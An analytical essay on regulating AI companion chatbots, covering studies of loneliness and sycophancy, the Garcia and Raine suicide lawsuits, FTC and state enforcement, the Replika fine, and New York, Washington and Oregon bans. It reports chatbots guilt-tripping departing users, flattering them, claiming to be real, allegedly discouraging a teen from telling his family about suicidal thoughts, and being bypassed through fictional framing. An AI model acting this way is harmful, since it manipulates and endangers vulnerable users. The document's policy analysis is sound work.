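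The study has limitations. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn $80 for complying. They may have expected to feel more sociable or made more effort. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and the statistical adjustment for this assumes that the available data account for who left. The result is still better evidence of displacement than a survey of heavy users, because participants were randomly assigned to stop.

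Romantic AI companions could compete with people more directly. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 and found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites a randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues in which, for some groups, investing in an AI relationship took time and energy away from human ones.

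### Do companions make people lonely, or do lonely people choose companions?

If a woman moved to a city where she knew nobody and downloaded a companion app, a survey that month would record a lonely user, even if the app was making her evenings more bearable. Surveying her again a year later would help, but she may have lost her job in the meantime, which could have made her both chat more and feel worse.

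Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn interprets the results to mean that loneliness leads people to AI companionship, which may then worsen it. This may well be right, but the evidence is a weak basis for a ban because the result depends on how loneliness is measured.

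*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those using them intensively at the second survey saw less of other people and had lower wellbeing. The links were small. Each extra standard deviation of intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each standard deviation of contact went with about 0.15 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a drop in wellbeing through reduced contact of only about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

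The study also provides weaker evidence about the order of events than its one-year length suggests. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as later chatbot use and wellbeing. Once they accounted for these later measures, chatbot use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. Also, 63% of the original participants did not return, and intensive users were among the most likely to drop out. The researchers corrected for this as far as they could, but the outcomes of those who left remain unknown.

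An average may also hide opposite effects in different groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. The finding is worrying because these users have the most to gain from company, but they are also the most likely to have been unhappy already. A year-long trial that randomly offered companions to isolated people would help show whether companions lower their wellbeing.

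### How far can a chatbot change someone's mind?

Persuasion need not be harmful. De Freitas and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A provider could also use this ability to sell things, and flattery seems to be one way of persuading people. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political views more extreme or made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict.

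Their own results were less consistent. In a further study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with a neutral one. In the three-week trial, however, people were more inclined to act on a sycophantic chatbot's advice. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easy to talk to, rather than because they found its advice more useful.

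Long exposure can change beliefs that users never discussed with the AI. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people talked about their feelings or British politics. After a month, users of the warm versions believed more strongly that AI systems really are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect. Someone who thinks a companion can suffer may find it harder to delete.

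None of these experiments tested whether people attached to a companion would buy what it recommended or accept a worse deal from an agent they trusted. Until one does, a rule on commercial persuasion would have to rely on what is known about advertising and salespeople.

### Which findings could support a ban?

The evidence on farewells is strong enough to justify a rule that specifically bans guilt, threats and restraint when a user tries to leave. These replies work against a decision the user has stated, and randomised experiments show that people stay longer without enjoying it more. That is reason enough for a ban, even without proof that the tactics cause loneliness or emotional dependence. Users would lose little, because a provider could still offer a clingy character to people who want one, letting it sulk within the story but accept a plain goodbye. The "one more thing" reply is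 harder to ban because a companion sometimes has something useful to add, such as a reminder about tomorrow's appointment.

A general ban on companions for adults would need much more evidence of harm. The trials found little or no average harm over a few weeks, and some people get real comfort from these products. The case for restricting sycophancy by law is stronger but still limited. Experiments support the claim that sycophancy affects people, but the effects are modest, and a law would have difficulty distinguishing flattery from kindness. The findings give providers good reason to measure and reduce sycophancy.

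The effects on children are the hardest to judge, because most participants in this research were adults. De Freitas and colleagues say that adolescents in particular need study and may be more vulnerable to emotional influence. Lawmakers who protect children first are relying on a reasonable judgment about development rather than on a result from these trials.

Trials are unlikely to detect rare disasters, such as the deaths alleged in lawsuits against chatbot companies. If a product seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would probably contain no case, and careful researchers would be monitoring participants to prevent one. Among ten million users, the same rate would mean a thousand people harmed. Finding them would require records from actual use, and providers hold most of those records.

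## What can courts and consumer regulators already do?

A lawsuit can force a provider to hand over such records, and it does not require a new law about AI companions. Injured people can sue over a defective product, consumer agencies can act against unfair or misleading business practices, and data protection authorities can punish the misuse of personal information. Lawmakers wrote these laws for other products, so the laws cover some harms from companions and chatbots well and others barely.

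### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. The *Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounts Garcia's unproven allegations, because a judge must take the plaintiff's allegations as true when deciding whether a case may go ahead.

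According to Garcia, Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, one of which asked him to stay faithful to it and ignore other women's romantic interest. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, spent more time alone in his room and quit his school basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. The app was rated for ages twelve and up until August 2024.

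Garcia mainly claimed that the app's design was defective. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. American courts generally ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. The second test suits companions well because safer designs already exist. The farewell audit found no manipulation by Flourish, so a rival could hardly argue that a companion has to plead with users who are leaving.

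The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment protected them and that the app was not a product. Character.AI said it sold software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, declining at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

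That line is easy to draw for a missing age check, which is plainly part of the app, but much harder for a character's request that a boy stay faithful to it. The provider will argue that the request is expression. The family's lawyers can reply that the defect lies in the training or the persona that made such requests likely.

The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury had to decide. They also settled four other cases, Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The families avoided years of litigation, but the settlement produced no verdict on the design and no ruling that binds other courts.

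Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasts the two companies' settlement with the social media companies' choice to fight similar claims in court. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California state courts held prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors (Bloomberg Law, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026). Those verdicts do not establish what a chatbot company owes its users, but more families will probably sue because of them.

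### The Raine family and the cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their case matters for the scope of the law because ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that was not sold to Adam as a companion.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, Adam Raine's parents claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, among other things. They allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from letting his family find out. When he said he was close to his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother knew only what Adam let him see, while it had seen everything and was still there. The Raines blame features that OpenAI chose: memory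 of intimate details, humanlike empathy, flattery, a habit of prolonging conversations and constant availability.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI weakened its own rules. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, the Raines say, OpenAI told it to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and never to leave the conversation, and in February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. If the Raines can prove the rule changes, they can point to the original rule as a safer alternative design that OpenAI had already used.

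OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company argues that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, consulted other sources, got around the safeguards by pretending to write about a character, and received more than a hundred suggestions to contact crisis services. But the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the company has also said some safeguards may fail in longer conversations.

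To prove causation under California law, the Raines must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, not that it was the only cause. Even so, nobody can observe how his last months would have gone with a different chatbot. OpenAI could cite the month-long trials of brief daily chats, but they are weak evidence about a suicidal teenager who sent hundreds of messages.

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together 12 cases against OpenAI in February, including the Raines', and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. The Raines had opposed the move. Joint handling should spare the courts from deciding the same questions twelve times, but it can delay a family that was ready to go first. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits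 in October and expect them to join the other 12. None of the coordinated cases seems to have reached trial by early December 2026.

Some of the plaintiffs are alive and claim psychological harm. Their cases may matter more for emotional dependence, because American courts have traditionally been reluctant to compensate emotional harm without a physical injury. Product liability also generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would do little for someone whose AI agent talked them into an overpriced holiday.

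### Unfair and deceptive practices

Regulators can enforce consumer protection law even when no one has died and no victim has been identified. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires proof that the company meant to do harm.

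*Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes a case in which deception might be easier to prove than wrongful death. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef with cognitive problems after a stroke, messaged with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot made by Meta. It repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. On his way to catch a train to New York, he fell and later died of his injuries. A wrongful-death claim would have to connect the chatbot to his fall near a parking lot. In a deception case, it might be enough to show that the chatbot made the false statement that persuaded him to travel. Meta could argue that a reasonable person would know Billie was software, but the FTC judges practices aimed at a vulnerable group from that group's point of view.

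Existing law is harder to apply to guilt trips. A companion that begs a user to stay may not say anything false about the world, so the FTC would probably have to show unfairness. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. The extra minute or so that people stayed in the farewell experiment would also look trivial, though the FTC can count a small harm to many people as substantial. It would have a stronger case where the tactic costs users money, as with the woman who had to pay to make up with her companion.

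In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they tested for harm to children, approved characters and made money from engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. A broader investigation of AI safety followed in 2026, and in October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Neither inquiry appears to have led to published findings or a case so far.

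Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, in separate but coordinated cases. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it promised safety, particularly to parents, while its products were harmful. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and build dependency. They also object to the collection of children's data, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. Florida had sued in June, and a federal judge later sent that case back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Texas has also sued, calling the chatbot addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

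The states have good reason to lead with deception claims, because they can compare a company's promises with its internal documents without having to define dependence. A company can reduce its risk, though, by promising less. Concealing an important danger can also be deceptive, but a provider that openly sold a clingy, possessive companion to adults would be hard to hold liable for deception.

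Penalties also differ between federal and state law. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Many state laws allow penalties for a first violation, so a provider may have more to fear from a group of state attorneys general than from the FTC.

### The Replika fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against the AI companion app Replika before any court had ruled on such an app. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the app, to stop processing Italian users' data. In May 2025 it announced a fine of 5 million euros for breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

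According to Browning, the Garante found that Luka had no proper legal basis for using people's data, such as valid and informed consent. Its privacy notices did not tell users clearly what it collected, why, or who received it. Luka also did too little to protect sensitive psychological information and had no way of verifying users' ages, even though it said Replika was for adults. The Garante also ordered Luka to give Italian users a new privacy policy and an easy way to exercise their rights, and to plan a tool for reporting inappropriate content.

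These grounds cover the information a companion could use to manipulate someone and the children who should not have been using the app, but not manipulation itself. A provider with clear notices, valid consent and working age checks could still have its companion beg users not to leave. The fine was also modest, since the regulation allows up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The early order was probably more useful than the fine, because it let the Garante restrict the app throughout Italy without waiting for an injured user to prove what caused the injury.

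### Does the threat of liability make products safer?

Courts rule on harm that has already happened, but companies plan for lawsuits in advance. Suppose a feature earns a provider $20 million and causes $50 million in injuries. The provider would drop the feature if it had to pay for all of them. But if only one in five injured people could prove the cause, it would expect to pay $10 million and would profit by keeping the feature. Punitive damages could make up the difference, but few cases end in them. Proof is likely to be the main difficulty with AI companions, because loneliness and depression have many other causes.

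Supporters of liability can reply that a lawsuit is expensive for a company even if it wins. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that such a company may still face extensive demands for documents about design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. A product manager who expects a jury to read the test results has a reason to fix a problem before launch. Strict liability also gives a provider less reason to avoid testing.

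Companies show some signs of responding to lawsuits. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued, as Watwe (2025) reports in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending. Both companies were also under pressure from journalists and lawmakers, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause. Both changes came after children had died and after millions of people were already using the products.

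The law professor Eric Goldman is more sceptical of these suits. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he suggests that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, or that lawyers may end up destroying the AI industry. Lawsuits seem unlikely to destroy companies of OpenAI's size, but a small provider might not survive even a successful defence. Fear of lawsuits could also make chatbots worse, since a provider might end every conversation that mentions suicide and leave some people with nobody to talk to. The Raines ask for narrower measures: age verification, refusal to provide methods of self-harm, and warnings about psychological dependency, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025).

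Liability is worth keeping, but it is a poor substitute for rules made in advance. It gives providers a reason to guard against severe injuries that no legislature foresaw. It does much less about small harms spread over millions of people, because nobody will sue over a slight loss of satisfaction with their friends. Companies also learn very little from it about what they must do before launch, particularly when the leading cases end in settlements. A specific ban would also help the courts, because in many American states breaking a safety law counts as evidence of negligence. An injured user could point to the forbidden feature instead of first persuading a jury that the design was unreasonable.

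## Which practices could a rule name and ban?

New York has probably gone furthest in naming the features it forbids. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that will ban providers from offering twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to anyone under 18, starting January 1, 2027. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reports that Hochul wanted to stop companies from offering children chatbots that promote self-harm or pose as friends.

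The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (S9051B, 2026) covers almost any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation, including ChatGPT. It exempts customer service bots and research or technical tools that cannot talk about anything else, as well as systems businesses use internally. Gioino (2026) points out in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* that the ban also applies to users whose age the provider has not confirmed. Adults who skip the age check will therefore get the restricted version too.

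### New York's twelve features

Five of the features involve posing as a person or a companion. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, even when it plays a fictional character. It may not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child or is an authority figure. It may not present anything as its personal opinion or make emotional appeals. The law also bans features that deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", about the chatbot's mechanical nature. The attorney general can ban other features by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors.

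The law bans four ways a chatbot can draw a child in. The first three are flattery and sycophancy, unprompted questions about the child's emotions, and replies that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety guardrails. The fourth is using health information or "matters personal to the user" that the child mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

The remaining three concern dangerous content. A chatbot may not promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse, and it may not produce sexually explicit material. It also may not encourage children to keep their chats secret, isolate themselves or avoid help from professionals and appropriate adults. This last ban would cover replies like those the Raines say discouraged Adam from letting his family find out about his suicidal thoughts.

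The attorney general's power to add features to the list lets New York respond when a provider switches to an unlisted tactic. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, opposed an earlier draft in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that this power has no legislative guardrails and would leave companies trying to comply with a list that keeps changing. The final text limits additions to features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, so the complaint goes too far. But simulating companionship is a broad category, and a company launching a product in March cannot know what the list will contain in September.

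The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages and the company's profits from the violation. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If each affected child counted as one, a feature that reached 1,000 children could cost a provider as much as $25 million. If each reply counted, the maximum would be far higher. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and a large provider might fear losing a model more than paying the fines.

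The attorney general can sue a company that "is about to engage in" a forbidden practice, so a case could begin before a product reaches anyone. The Business Council had objected that the earlier draft let injured people sue for punitive damages and presumed that the chatbot had caused a child's self-harm unless the company proved otherwise. Lawmakers dropped private lawsuits from the final law, so only the attorney general can sue, and enforcement will depend on how many cases that office can handle.

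### Washington, Oregon and Colorado

Washington and Oregon wrote shorter lists that focus on emotional manipulation. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that came out of the House, names eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that providers must take reasonable measures to keep away from minors. Four of them are prompting a child to come back for emotional support, praising the child excessively to build attachment, imitating a romantic partner, and acting lonely or hurt when the child wants to leave. The others are isolating children from family and friends, encouraging them to keep things from their parents, discouraging breaks, and asking for purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship going. The enacted law keeps the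 duty to prevent such techniques, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, and IAPP's *A view from DC* confirms that it still covers romantic bonds and purchases.

New York's longer list has no item on purchases. If the companion that blocked a woman until she paid to win it back had done the same to a 16-year-old, Washington's rule would apply directly, but New York's attorney general would have to treat the quarrel as an emotional appeal or a simulated relationship.

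The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) forbids reward loops, which the other two lists omit. A provider must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving a minor rewards or affirmations "on a variable schedule or otherwise" to keep the minor engaged. A variable schedule gives rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. An example would be an app that unpredictably unlocked a new outfit for the character after a long chat. The bill also bans simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, and any other attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy, when a user tries to end a conversation, cut down their use or delete an account. It does not name secrecy or isolation from family. Users who suffer a loss or other injury can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement relies less on a public official.

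The three states also hold providers to different standards. Washington and Oregon require reasonable measures, so a company that trained and tested its model carefully has a defence if the model still gives one bad reply. New York instead makes it unlawful to provide the unsafe feature. A provider there could still argue that a single bad reply is not a "design feature", the law's term, but no court has yet ruled on this.

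Oregon's rule on rewards and several of Washington's bans apply only if the provider has a particular purpose. Washington, for example, forbids excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". A provider whose model had learned to flatter from user ratings could honestly deny any such purpose. New York avoids this problem by banning flattery whatever its purpose, but it also bans a good deal of harmless flattery.

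Connecticut instead bars providers from offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). This resembles the "should have known" standard and makes providers consider those interactions before launch. But the word "capable" makes the rule hard to meet, because a determined teenager can get a language model to write almost anything.

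Colorado's law, which also takes effect in 2027, covers any bot that simulates human conversation. It restricts bots from presenting themselves as members of licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys. On August 11, 2026, the state's attorney general released proposed rules, which Tobey and colleagues think may shape how Colorado enforces the law. Detailed rules like these work fairly well against manipulative tactics, since an agency can usually revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

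### Four replies to a goodnight

Suppose a 15-year-old tells her companion that she is going to bed, and the provider knows her age. The table applies the wording of the three lists to four possible replies. For Washington and Oregon, "forbidden" means the provider must take reasonable measures to prevent the reply.

| The companion's reply | New York | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Goodnight. Sleep well." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
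| "Goodnight, and good luck tomorrow. You said yesterday that the race was making you nervous." | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Wait, there's one more thing you'll want to hear." | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |
| "Leaving already? I'll be so lonely without you." | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Washington, Oregon and New York all forbid the guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye. The Washington and Oregon lists describe the tactic itself, which makes it easier for a product team to recognise. New York's list forbids it indirectly, without mentioning goodbyes, because a companion that claims to be lonely is suggesting that it has human emotions and making an emotional appeal.

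The companion accepts the girl's goodbye and wishes her luck, and most parents would be glad to see that message. New York forbids it because the companion uses something personal from the day before and brings up her nerves without being asked. The memory limit serves a purpose because a system that remembers a child's fears can exploit them, but the limit also applies to a companion that remembers a fear in order to be kind. The month-long British trial gave little evidence that limiting memory prevents attachment.

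The memory limit could make a chatbot less safe. If a boy mentions suicide on Monday and asks on Tuesday how many painkillers are in a packet, the chatbot should connect the two. On its face, New York's law forbids this, because the first conversation concerns the boy's mental health. The law leaves in place an earlier New York statute that requires safeguards for users in crisis, so a court might read the two laws together and allow the chatbot to use the earlier conversation. An explicit exception for safety would have been better.

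The "one more thing" reply kept people longest in the farewell experiment, but two of the three lists may not cover it. New York's wording does not clearly cover it because the reply expresses no emotion and claims no relationship. The attorney general could add it by regulation, most easily if the reply was deceptive because the companion had nothing worthwhile to say. Oregon's rule covers guilt and sympathy but not curiosity. Washington's ban on statements designed to discourage breaks seems to cover the reply, if someone can show that the provider designed it for that purpose.

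A better rule might require a companion to accept a clear goodbye and forbid it from trying to delay the user, except to deal with an urgent safety matter. That would cover appeals to curiosity as well as guilt, and still allow the good-luck message.

### Flattery, opinions and tutors

The most persuasive objections to S9051B concern its vague terms. In a memo, the Business Council gives the example of a tutoring program that tells a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." Deserved praise is arguably not flattery, but the sentence does express an opinion, and the law bans "personal opinions" without defining them. Other examples in the memo are weaker. The Business Council worries that the law would prohibit "How can I help you today?", which is hardly a question about emotions. It also objects to a ban on words such as "I" and "my", but lawmakers later removed that ban.

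CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, similarly argued in a letter to the legislature that companies could not tell in advance whether an output would count as flattery or use "matters personal to the user". The draft it quoted applied when a chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety. The final law bans flattery outright, so the objection is now stronger. CCIA also warned that a ban on encouraging children to "self-isolate" could prohibit basic public health advice, such as telling a teenager with an infectious disease to stay at home. Lawmakers could fix this by using Washington's wording, which refers to isolation from family or friends.

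Bans could affect tutoring tools in several ways. A program that introduces itself as a child's maths tutor may be claiming a professional relationship or an authority role. A history program that speaks as Abraham Lincoln presents itself as a human character. If a pupil mentions her dyslexia in one session, a reading assistant may not be allowed to use that fact in the next, because it could count as health information. CCIA raises a related concern about special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils. The Business Council adds that losing such tools would hurt poorer families most, since they may use them in place of a private tutor.

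Gluck reports that Washington exempts narrow tools tied to a curriculum, provided they do not offer open-ended companionship, while Oregon exempts software that operates solely for education. New York's exemption for research and technical assistance might cover a program that discusses only maths, but the text does not mention education.

The law's supporters reply that the trouble often starts with schoolwork. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that backed the bill, argues that children who move from homework to personal topics are more likely to treat the answers as advice from a trusted friend. Adam Raine also began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, cited Raine's death when the chamber passed it unanimously in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's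 *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), Bores argued that without such rules "we cannot look New York parents in the eyes any longer" and claim to take children's safety seriously.

This is a good reason to cover general-purpose chatbots and to be wary of exempting a product merely because its provider calls it educational. It doesn't justify barring a program that can only discuss fractions from telling a child that she did well. Washington's exemption addresses both concerns, because a tutoring program loses the exemption once it starts offering companionship.

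The sponsors have said less about vagueness. Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026), an AI-written summary of the debate that contains some errors, describes the target as repeated, uncritical reinforcement. That would be a sensible definition of sycophancy, but the law does not include it. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the law's wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can clarify the terms by regulation, and should do so before bringing a case about flattery.

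The two sides also disagree about timing. The Business Council wanted New York to wait and see how its existing companion law worked, since that law had been in force for only about six months. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced the bill, argued in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* that delay would leave more children open to exploitation. Both arguments have some force, but for different items on the list. The state doesn't need more data to decide that a chatbot should not tell a child to hide things from her parents. It is harder to decide how much a chatbot should remember about a child, and experience with the existing law might have helped with that.

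CCIA also warns that strict rules could push minors toward foreign or underground companions. Some teenagers will certainly look for them, particularly if the permitted products become dull. This is another reason for a list that bans manipulation but lets chatbots be friendly.

A rule can most easily name and ban practices that an inspector can recognise from the reply itself and that a good product doesn't need. These include pleading or making threats when a child wants to leave, telling a child to keep secrets from her parents, claiming to be human, and demanding payment to preserve a relationship. Flattery and memory are harder to ban by name because the same words or the same remembered fact can help one child and harm another.

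### Is a chatbot's output speech?

American courts could strike down even a well-drafted list of banned practices. The First Amendment limits how far governments can restrict speech, and a rule about what a chatbot may write looks very much like such a restriction.

Whether the First Amendment protects an AI companion's replies is unsettled. The Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that it protects video games, and providers can argue that they shape a model's replies through training and instructions much as a game studio shapes what its characters say. But a studio's writers choose their characters' lines, whereas nobody at an AI company chooses, or usually sees, what a model says to a particular child.

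In 2025 Judge Conway declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage of Garcia's case because she found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She did, however, let the company rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive information. A state therefore can't win simply by showing that a chatbot has no speech rights, because its users, including teenagers, may still have a right to read its output.

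If the output is speech, how strictly courts review a rule depends on whether it targets the content of that speech. Most laws that do so face strict scrutiny, which means that the state must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. Few laws pass this test. A law that applies regardless of content usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which means that it must serve an important public interest and not burden speech substantially more than necessary.

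A ban on sending minors any notification after midnight regulates design because it applies whatever the notification says, while a ban on telling a child "I'll be lonely without you" regulates content. JCOTS advises legislators to regulate design features rather than content, and Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* describes New York's bill as design-based. Yet the law defines nine of its twelve features by the outputs they generate. A court may well treat the restrictions on at least some of these features as content regulation and apply strict scrutiny.

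New York would then need good evidence. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed a correlation with aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. The case for banning guilt-inducing farewells is stronger because it rests on randomised experiments, but the participants were adults and the state would be defending a law about children. It would have very little evidence for the ban on personal opinions.

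Some bans have a firmer legal basis. States have long been able to keep sexually explicit material from minors, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required pornography sites to check users' ages. Governments can also forbid companies to mislead their customers, which would help defend a ban on chatbots claiming to be human. Under New York's law, if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so the ban on encouraging secrecy could remain in force even if the ban on flattery were struck down.

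Vagueness creates a separate constitutional problem. A law must give people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts are especially strict about this when speech is involved, because a company unsure of what is banned will also avoid speech that is allowed. A provider worried about $25,000 penalties might make its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings with teenagers at all. That would prevent some manipulation, but worried teenagers would also lose the patient answers they might have gotten late at night.

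By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have sued over S9051B. But Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced on November 13 that NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, was suing to block a related law that requires social media services to display warnings written by the state. That case is about forcing companies to speak, so it bears more on mandatory chatbot disclosures than on banned features. Still, it suggests that a challenge to the chatbot law would not be surprising, and a company could ask a court to suspend the law before any child has used a compliant product.

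### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could make much of this dispute irrelevant by passing a law that overrides state rules on AI. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, after objections that included the loss of state protections for children.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asking officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the practical threat comes from the lawsuits and any law Congress passes.

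Under the order, the draft law should not override state child safety protections. This gives states a reason to write their lists for minors, apart from the evidence about who is most at risk. The exception would not cover a ban on manipulating lonely adults. It also applies to the proposal for Congress and does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law that it considers unconstitutional.

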